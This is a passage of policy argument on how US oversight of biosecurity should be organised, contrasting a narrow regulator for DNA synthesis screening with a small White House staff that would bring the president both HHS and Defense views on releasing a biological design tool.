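This objection is strongest against a White House office that runs everything and weakest against a regulator with a narrow job and statutory authority. DNA screening suits such a regulator because suppliers need one list and one set of tests, and few people object to the goal. The release of a design tool is different because HHS and Defense may agree on what the tool can do and still disagree on how to weigh the benefit to patients against the risk of an attack. Neither department should settle that alone. A small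 White House staff could bring the president both opinions before a deadline, while the departments kept their own powers in case he later dismissed the staff.
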